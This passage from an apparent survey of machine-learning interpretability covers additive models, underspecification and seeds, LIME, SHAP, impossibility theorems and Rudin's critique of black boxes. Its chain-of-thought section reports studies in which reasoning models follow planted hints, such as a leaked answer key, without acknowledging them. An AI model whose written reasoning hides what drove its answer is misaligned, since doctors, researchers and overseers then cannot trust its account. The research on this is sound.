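where ŷ is the model's prediction. In the heartbeat example ŷ equals s. If the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal, this gives 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. Neuroscientists still use the conversion. In *An Examination of Task-Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, researchers applied it to their classifiers' weights before interpreting them.

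### Misreading additive models

Recent work extends the problem to the curves of additive models. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025), Clark, Wilming and colleagues argue that these models, like linear ones, can appear to give importance to inputs that carry no information about the outcome. Better training would not help, because the most accurate model has to use such inputs, known as suppressors. In a March 2026 slide about the paper, Clark and colleagues refer to "the illusion of 'intrinsic interpretability'". That goes too far if interpretability means knowing what each part does in the model, but it is a fair criticism of reading the curves as facts about the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports the same fault in common methods for explaining more complex models.

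Clark and colleagues' remedy, PatternGAM, adapts Haufe's conversion for curves and measures importance by relating each input to the outcome separately. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that this misses inputs that matter only in combination. If the outcome is whether two coins landed the same way, neither coin predicts it alone, but the two together determine it.

Their main example shows why considering the inputs together is also risky. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading follows

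glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. They assume that 15 percent of patients have diabetes and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10. From these assumptions one can derive the best model for predicting diabetes, which is a logistic regression:

score = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

A patient with a glucose reading of 135 who ate 20 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast almost certainly has diabetes. If the patient ate 110 grams, the probability is below 0.1 percent, because the breakfast explains the reading. A negative weight on carbohydrates therefore helps a model predict diabetes, although a large breakfast does not protect anyone from it. Martin and Haufe argue that nobody can tell from the data and the model alone whether such a weight reflects a protective effect. Their own importance score requires a causal diagram,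 and with one, it assigns carbohydrates no importance.

Correlated inputs can also lead an additive model to attribute an effect to the wrong input, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) showed on artificial data in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. The outcome depended directly on three inputs, x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ was almost exactly the square of another input, x₃. They trained additive models whose curves were small neural networks. The typical prediction error was 0.528 with the three true inputs and 0.539 with x₃ in place of x₅. That gap is about one standard deviation of the error across training runs, yet the second model attributes to x₃ an effect that belongs to x₅. Zhang and colleagues think one stable model may be enough for automating a decision. For people who want to learn about the data, they recommend giving experts several models that predict about equally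 well, since the experts may know which inputs could be causes.

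## Algorithmic transparency, or what is known about training

Lipton's third test applies to the training algorithm, not to the finished model. A learning method has algorithmic transparency if people understand how its training behaves, for instance if they can prove that it will reach a single solution even on new data. Such a proof would give some confidence in a system that retrains automatically as data arrive. Lipton thought that linear models pass this test and that deep learning fails it, because deep learning's training procedures work well in practice but nobody could explain how, or guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

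### When training has one answer

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the known outputs. In logistic regression, a patient with diabetes adds ln(1 + e^(−score)) to the loss, so a score of 0.1 adds 0.64 and a score of −3 adds 3.05. A patient without diabetes adds ln(1 + e^(score)).

This loss is convex, which means the loss halfway between two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their two losses. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill on a convex loss cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. But many sets of weights may share the lowest loss.

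Regularised logistic regression adds a penalty to the loss, usually a small multiple of the sum of the squared parameters. This penalty guarantees a single solution by preventing different sets of parameters from tying for the best. Suppose two different sets did tie for the lowest total of loss and penalty. Halfway between them, the loss would be no higher than the average of their two losses, and the penalty would be lower than the average of their two penalties. The total there would be lower than the supposed minimum, so the two sets cannot both be the best.

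Without the penalty on squared weights, a linear model may have many solutions. Suppose a bank's data contain each applicant's income x in two columns by mistake. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all add 2x to the score, so the three models make the same predictions and have the same loss. The sums of their squares are 4, 2 and 34, so the penalty favors (1, 1). The lasso penalizes absolute values, which add up to 2, 2 and 8, so it does not distinguish between the first two. Whether a linear model has one solution therefore depends on the data and the penalty. The choice of solution affects predictions when the columns stop matching. If the second column contains only zeros, for example, the three models add 2x, x and 5x.

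D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found something similar in genomics in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Polygenic risk scores are linear models that predict a trait from genetic variants. Many variants are closely correlated, so developers group them and keep one from each group. The researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on new people from the mostly British population used for training. Their performance varied far more on a non-British group, and a score's rank in the first group only weakly predicted its rank in the second (correlation 0.135). D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Such models may behave differently on other data.

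Training that always reaches the same solution can still produce a bad model. Regularised logistic regression trained on the same pneumonia records would reach the same weights every time, including one that makes asthma appear protective.

### Why neural networks have many answers

If someone swaps two units in a network's middle layer, along with their weights, the network still computes the same function, so a layer of three units has six equivalent orderings and a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

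Swapping units also shows that the loss is not convex. If it were, the point halfway between two perfect solutions would also be perfect. A network can compute the absolute value of x with two middle units, one that passes on x when x is positive and one that passes on −x when x is negative. Their input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units makes the weights −1 and 1, and the network is just as accurate. Halfway between the two solutions, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input.

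Swaps don't change a network's predictions, but training can also end at networks that compute different functions, which is a more serious problem. A number called the random seed determines the random starting parameters and the random order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which shared one round of training on 300 million images and differed only in the random start of a second round. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies and, in brackets, the standard deviation between them in percentage points. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

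| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on altered ones, so a developer could not use the usual test set to identify the more robust copies. BiT was more accurate on every kind of image, but its copies still varied.

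The researchers found the same thing in models meant for practical use. Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). The researchers also trained BERT, a widely used language model, from five seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models were about equally good at the task, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more than chance would explain for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

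Underspecification differs from the asthma problem, where the misleading pattern was in the records and several types of model learned it. The copies of the eye program learned from the same images with the same method but behaved differently, so the behavior a hospital got would have depended on chance.

### What researchers have learned since

Theorists have made some mathematical progress on predicting which solution a training procedure will reach when many fit the data equally well. They call the procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, covers the cases where the answer is known.

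If a linear model has a duplicated income column, it may fit equally well with any two weights on those columns that sum to 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the columns are identical, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), and training that starts at (8, 0) ends at (5, −3). More generally, if a linear model has more weights than examples and training starts from zero with very small steps, any solution it reaches that fits the data exactly is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A penalty on the squared weights gives the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

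Even with the same data and loss, the weights that training finds depend on how the developer writes the model. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 1, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it. Ordinary training from zero gives (0.2, 0.4). If the developer instead writes each weight as the square of another number and trains those numbers from tiny equal starting values, the weights approach (0, 0.5), which ignores the first input.

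Deep networks also multiply parameters together, but in far more complicated ways, and nobody has a comparable general rule for them. Zhao reports that even when the model is one matrix multiplied by its own transpose, the natural conjecture about which solution training tends to reach is false in general. The theorems often assume that training reaches an exact fit. The step size, the random order of examples and the choice of optimiser can also change the path training takes.

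Experiments have made it clearer when abilities and internal components appear during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, to see how much the seed matters. At every size, the models started to do better than chance on multiple-choice questions after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier work had found that several recognisable components form in these models between two and ten billion tokens. Researchers have followed training more closely in small networks, such as one that learns modular addition.

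But despite the regular timing, the models were not identical. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds gave the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 and then settled at about 0.5, although accuracy was similar for nearly all the seeds.

Larger models may be more consistent across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models' next-token predictions became similar early in training, diverged sharply and then slowly converged again. The larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the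 starting parameters differed.

Randomness in training makes it hard to compare training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions, for which the usual margin of error is 3.4 percentage points. Changing only the fine-tuning seed moved the score by about twice that margin. A developer who runs each of two methods once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

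*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the best evidence on why seeds matter. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, using code names for the cities and never giving their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating angles between lines that join cities, using questions whose cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. They tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The models' losses before fine-tuning were within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

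The difference came from the internal map of the cities that each model had formed. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates in a separate version of the experiment, average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 percent, while shuffled coordinates did not help. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal map, and these reached 27 and 28 percent accuracy, but stayed near 7 percent when trained to imitate its outputs instead. Transferring internal representations also worked in versions of the language models that van der Wal and colleagues had trained, though the rest of the evidence comes from an artificial world.

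Finding the cause has not made it possible to predict reliably which models will generalise well. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well. A test of the internal map before fine-tuning did better, but placed only 7 of those 15 in its top tenth. Lipton asked for a guarantee before training, but Yang and Park could not reliably identify these models even afterwards.

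### How the phrase changed its meaning

Some later surveys kept Lipton's definition. In *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define algorithmic transparency as understanding the training process, and they say that the lack of a unique solution makes deep models less transparent.

Two other surveys define algorithmic transparency in terms of prediction rather than training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as the user's ability to "understand the process followed by the model to produce any given output". Belle and Papantonis refer to "the procedure the model goes through in order to generate its output". Their example is the nearest-neighbours method, which is easy to follow because it finds the stored case most like the new one and copies its label.

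However, people can also follow a neural network's procedure in this sense, because every step is a multiplication, an addition or a simple function. Both surveys exclude networks because of their training, where the loss is hard to analyse and the solution is only approximate. These are good reasons to say that networks fail Lipton's test, but they don't affect whether a user can follow a calculation from input to output. Readers therefore have to check which meaning of "algorithmic transparency" a survey uses.

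### Whether the three levels are nested

If the levels are nested, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold, a simulatable model is also decomposable, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. Slack and colleagues' tree is already an exception, because it is simulatable but its meaningless inputs keep it from being decomposable. A smaller tree can test the third level as well. Suppose it has three questions about a bank's anonymous columns. The first is whether V14 is above 0.2, and the answer determines whether the next is about V3 or V9. A person can run the tree in two steps, but it is not decomposable under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' rule that every input must be readily interpretable.

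The tree is algorithmically transparent in their sense, since a person can follow the path to the answer. A person can't tell from the tree alone whether it is transparent in Lipton's sense, because the same tree could come from a training program that searches every tree of this size and proves that none fits the data better, or from one that chooses one question at a time with no such proof.

A decomposable model can also lack a unique solution. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. Both have plain meanings, but early in an outbreak the case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the number of infectious days. A transmission rate of 0.35 with 4 infectious days and a rate of 0.2 with 10 days both give growth of 0.1 a day. In the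 model, infections peak at about 5 percent of the population in the first case and about 15 percent in the second.

Nesting also conflicts with Lipton's trade-off, in which a developer may have to give up algorithmic transparency to keep inputs that people can understand. If every decomposable model were algorithmically transparent, developers would never face that choice. The nesting holds only in that a simulatable model is algorithmically transparent in the surveys' sense. This is true by definition, because someone who works through every step of a model has followed it from input to output.

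## Post-hoc explanation, or information drawn from an opaque model

Post-hoc explanation requires none of the three levels of transparency. Lipton describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation, which are text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. Some depend much more closely than others on the calculation behind the prediction, which affects what a user may conclude from them.

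### Text

People often justify their decisions in words, and developers can train a program to produce similar justifications for a model's decisions. In one system that Lipton describes, a player model chooses actions and a writer model, trained on explanations by human players, generates comments on the strategy. The writer model takes in the player model's internal representation of the situation and predicts the explanation a human player would most probably have given. A user may conclude that a person might have given this reason for the move, but not that it was the player model's actual reason, because nothing in the writer model's training depended on why the player model made the move.

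One product recommender links words and predictions more closely. It predicts ratings from a short list of numbers for each user and each product, and the same numbers must also predict the topics in the product's reviews. Training alternates between reducing the error in the ratings and making the review text more probable. To explain a recommendation, the developers find the numbers on which the user and product match and print the most typical words of the corresponding topics. If the words are "bitter", "citrus" and "hops", the user may conclude that the number behind them raised the predicted rating. But it is still a guess that the number measures a taste for hoppy beer, and Lipton notes that researchers have questioned interpreting topics by their top words.

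### Visualisation

A network layer with hundreds of units represents each input as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A technique called t-SNE maps these points onto a plane so that points that were close together are likely to stay close. If scans of one kind of tumour form a cluster on the map, a doctor might conclude that the layer represents them similarly. The map doesn't show whether later layers use this similarity to make the prediction.

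Other methods produce pictures from the network itself. Researchers at Google chose units inside an image classifier and repeatedly altered a photograph to increase those units' activity. For some units, dog faces appeared all over the picture. Lipton thinks this happened because the network had learned from many photographs of animals. He also describes an experiment in which Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded how a layer deep inside a classifier represented a photograph. Then they started with random pixels and adjusted them until the layer represented them in nearly the same way. The result closely resembled the original, so the layer had kept most of the photograph's information. But the classifier may not use all the information a layer keeps.

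### Gradients

The simplest local explanation is the gradient, which gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In a linear model these rates are the weights, so for every patient the gradient of the invented diabetes score is 0.04 for glucose, 0.05 for body mass index and −0.2 for exercise sessions.

In most other models the gradient differs from case to case. Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs:

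f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

The output x₁x₂ changes at rate x₂ when x₁ changes and at rate x₁ when x₂ changes, so its gradient is (x₂, x₁). At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3). Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output from 3 to 3.1, and adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it to 3.3, so x₂ seems to matter three times as much. At (1, 3) the gradient is (3, 1), and x₁ seems to matter three times as much, though the output is still 3. The ranking reverses where the two inputs are equal, so even (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1) have opposite rankings, though by a small margin. Anyone who took the explanation of one case as a description of the whole model would rank the inputs wrongly in the other.

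For an image classifier, a developer can compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every pixel and display it as a heat map called a saliency map. A user may conclude that small changes to the highlighted pixels would change the score most. Lipton warns that the map can mislead people about what the network focuses on, since changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Later tests showed that some saliency maps barely depend on the network's trained parameters.

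### LIME

Fitting a surrogate model near the input is another way to get a local explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, even if the black box uses some other representation. The parts of a text are its words, and the parts of an image are patches of similar pixels. Each part has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

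L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The terms have these meanings:

- f is the black box, and x is the input whose prediction needs explaining.
- g is a candidate explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, which add up a weight for each part that is present.
- πₓ sets how much each altered version z of the input counts, according to its distance D from x. The formula is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), and a smaller σ makes the explanation more local.
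- L measures how badly g imitates f near x. It is the sum of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the altered versions, where z′ is the list of ones and zeros for version z.
- Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so it simply limits the length of the explanation.

The program deletes random words, runs the black box on each shortened text and fits the linear model g to the predictions. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the program chooses them with the lasso and then fits their weights by least squares. The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight.

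The weights depend on how local the explanation is. Suppose a black box scores reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a user wants to know why "not good" got 0.1. Keeping or deleting each of the two words gives four versions of the text. In the invented example below, the narrow setting multiplies a version's weight by 0.2 for each deleted word, and the wide setting weights all versions equally.

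| Version | Black box's score | Weight, narrow setting | Weight, wide setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| no words | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 |

The narrow setting gives "not" a weight of −0.7 and "good" a weight of −0.1, while the wide setting gives −0.5 and +0.1. Both answers are reasonable, because deleting "good" from this review would raise its score from 0.1 to 0.3, but the word has a positive effect when averaged over the four versions. A user who sees only one list can't tell which of these effects it describes.

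Ribeiro and colleagues showed how useful such a list can be by applying LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94 percent accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Like Lipton's basketball classifier, this one had learned an accidental pattern in its training data. The researchers could see from the explanation where to look, and the word counts, which anyone can check, confirmed the problem.

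Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. If the black box is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model may fit it. They suggest reporting how well the linear model g matched the black box on the altered versions of the input, which would warn users of the second problem.

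### Explanation by example

A program can also explain a prediction by finding similar cases. It records the activity of a network's middle layer for the new case and for each training case, then returns the training cases whose activity is closest to that of the new case. Suppose the layer has two units, and a new scan produces the values 0.9 and 0.2. A training scan with values of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.14 away, and one with 0.1 and 0.9 is 1.06 away, so the program shows the doctor the closer scan. Lipton compares this to doctors who cite case studies in support of a treatment.

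The doctor may conclude that the layer represents the two scans similarly, and she can judge whether the tumours look alike. She doesn't learn why the network represents them similarly, which might be because of the tumours' shape or a mark the same scanner left on both images. The program looks for similar cases after the network has made its prediction, whereas in the nearest-neighbours method the stored cases determine the prediction.

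### The case for explaining afterwards

The main practical argument for post-hoc explanation is that developers can train whichever model predicts best and explain it later, without losing accuracy. Rudin, though, disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. Since LIME works on any model, developers can also use it to compare a random forest with a neural network, and keep using it after replacing either one.

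Lipton pointed out that people can explain their own decisions only post hoc. Patients still find a doctor's reasons useful, so anyone who rejects all post-hoc explanations from machines would have to say why such explanations are acceptable from people.

Lipton also uses human explanations to show how post-hoc explanations can mislead. Journalists and social scientists have found that attributing admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality often disguises racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones, whether they mean to or not. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this deliberately in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, building discriminatory classifiers whose explanations looked harmless.

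### What attribution scores cannot establish

Gradients and LIME are feature attribution methods, which give each input a score for its part in a prediction. Gradients can miss an input that matters. If a model's output is x or 1, whichever is smaller, then the gradient at x = 5 is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Two popular methods therefore compare the case with a baseline, such as typical training data or an all-black image. SHAP switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values in every possible order and averages the change that each input causes. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

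Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline. For the model that multiplies its inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give each input a score of 1.5 at (3, 1) and at (1, 3). These scores divide up the output of 3, but they don't show that raising x₂ would have three times the effect of raising x₁ at (3, 1) and a third of the effect at (1, 3).

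People nevertheless use such scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores can't guarantee a correct prediction. Suppose two lenders' models rate loan applicants using only their income, x, measured in some unit. Lender A's model outputs x. Lender B's model outputs 2x up to an income of 2 and 6 − x above that. Both models output 0 at a baseline income of 0 and 3 at an income of 3, so any complete method must give income a score of 3 in both. But if an applicant's income rises from 3 to 4, her rating rises to 4 with lender A and falls to 2 with lender B.

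The theorem covers models with many inputs and any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls with income. The rule has some chance of being right about the rising model on which it does worst, and some chance of being right about the falling model on which it does worst. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, a total the user could match by tossing a coin. This holds for any class of models rich enough to include bent lines like lender B's, such as ordinary neural networks.

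This worst-case result does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular network. For linear models, these methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the gradient reliably reveals whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. A user who can run the model can also try different input values. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would identify more than 90 percent of the models that react to a small change, with no false alarms, if the output can't change faster than the inputs.

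To find out whether the problem arises in practice, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The tests used small networks and changes to single inputs or pixels, so they don't show how well the scores would do for larger regions of an image.

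Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one input is not informative, because the function may bend immediately beyond that point. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the function has only gentle slopes and curves. They recommend that developers disclose such properties or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that local explanations without this support would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

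### Reasoning written before the answer

In Lipton's examples of text explanation, the words had no part in producing the decision they explained. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It computes the answer from both the question and this written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, so the text is partly an explanation and partly a step in the computation.

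How much the written reasoning matters as a step toward the answer depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried three ways of predicting the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from unfinished reasoning. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The third had another language model read the text to see whether it had reached an answer. On questions that mostly tested recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the reading model could find an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the reading model still lagged behind the other two methods on these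 questions, but by less than on the recall questions.

Even text that contributes to the answer can be wrong about the calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may give the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. Someone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

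Researchers usually can't check written reasoning against the true reasons for an answer, so they plant a reason and see whether the text mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the model chose D with the cue and another answer without it. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's effect, and repeating the remark did not count. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the professor's influence in 59 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent for the non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rates for other cues were much lower. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost none of the models gave the question as the reason.

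Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on twelve reasoning models with publicly available parameters. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One kind, which only reordered the options, rarely changed an answer, and he left it out of the main count. The other five changed the answer to the suggested one 10,276 times. A language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the twelve models.

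| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

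The percentages depend heavily on the test. When Young used keyword searches backed by three other language models as judges, the overall figure rose to 82.6 percent. He found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but reports that an earlier study with the same kinds of hint found 39 percent. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed since. The safer conclusion is that written reasoning often omits an influence, at a rate that varies by model and hint.

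People who read only a model's final answer, and not its reasoning, learn less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. The reverse happened in 0.5 percent.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests which call a model's written reasoning unfaithful when it omits a hint confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since a short text must leave out much of a network's calculation. They found that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning even if the text never mentions it. Allowing the models more computation also increased mentions of the hint, to as much as 90 percent in some settings. But when the text omits the hint, a doctor who reads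 it to find out what influenced a diagnosis still doesn't learn about the hint.

Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning for that kind of information. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7 percent of the papers used the written reasoning as evidence of how a model reached its answers, in ways that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40 percent.

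## The case for replacing explained models with interpretable ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should stop using models that need explaining wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone, as in medicine or criminal justice. Many other researchers have responded to unreliable explanations by looking for better ones.

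Rudin's argument concerns surrogate models, such as the linear model that LIME fits near one input. If the surrogate matched the black box on every input, it could make the predictions itself and nobody would need the black box. Otherwise, it is wrong about some inputs, and users can't tell which. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time gives a wrong explanation 10 percent of the time, so in her view people can't trust its explanation of any particular case, or the black box either. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design, because such a model's explanation is the calculation it performs.

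Rudin doesn't offer a single definition of an interpretable model. She writes that developers usually constrain a model's form so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know, for example by requiring the predicted risk to rise with a certain input. For tables of data she often recommends sparse models, which use few inputs or conditions, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Such a model would also be simulatable in Lipton's sense. In other fields she accepts looser constraints.

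### Whether a partial explanation has to be false

A short description can sometimes match a large model exactly. Suppose 501 decision trees each test whether a patient's blood pressure is above a different cut-off, and the majority decides. The result is yes exactly when the blood pressure is above the 251st-lowest cut-off, so that single test can replace all 501 trees. Rudin allows for such cases and says that the original model would then be interpretable. But until somebody finds the single test, the trees are a black box to the clinic, so in this case the clinic gets its interpretable model by explaining the black box. There is no reason to expect such a short equivalent for most large networks.

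An example in Rudin's own appendix shows that an explanation can also leave out most of a model without being false. A lender's model denies a loan if an applicant meets any one of a set of conditions, such as having at least four bad past trades (credit accounts), or having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Even if the model had hundreds of conditions, a rejected applicant would need to see only one that she met, because it was enough to reject her regardless of the rest of her record.

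The lender can give this explanation because the model consists of separate conditions. Neural networks don't, but some partial statements about them are also exact. The gradient, for example, correctly describes the effect of very small changes to the input. So Rudin's first step applies to surrogates meant to imitate the black box, not to every explanation of one.

Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the black box can also compare their predictions for the case at hand and ignore the explanation when they differ. However, the surrogate may agree with the black box for the wrong reason. Suppose a black box predicts that a defendant will be arrested again if he has more than three prior offences, and uses no other information. In one county, 80 of 100 defendants from group A and 10 of 100 from group B have more than three. A surrogate that predicts arrest for everyone in group A and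 nobody in group B agrees with the black box on 170 of the 200 defendants. For the 80 flagged defendants in group A, it would attribute the black box's prediction to their group, although the black box has no information about groups.

Rudin therefore wants people to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends". She adds that a correct explanation may still give too little information. Her example is two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same, so they show which part of the picture matters but not what the network does with it.

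Rudin grants that explanations can help developers find faults. One network for reading chest X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She thinks its developers would have noticed this sooner with an interpretable model, or even an explained one.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested after release. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. ProPublica's reporters didn't have the formula, so they fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. In that model the score depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

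According to Rudin, the reporters should not have concluded that COMPAS uses race. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, while a linear model can add only a fixed amount for each year of age. If the true relationship with age is a curve, the linear model will be wrong at some ages, and if the defendants' ages differ by race, the race term will absorb part of the error. Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history, and outsiders can't settle the question while the formula is secret. Even if she is right, COMPAS could still make more mistakes about one race than another, since a model can do that without having race as an input.

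As an alternative she presents a model that a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from records in Broward County, Florida. A judge would go down the list and stop at the first rule that applies:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
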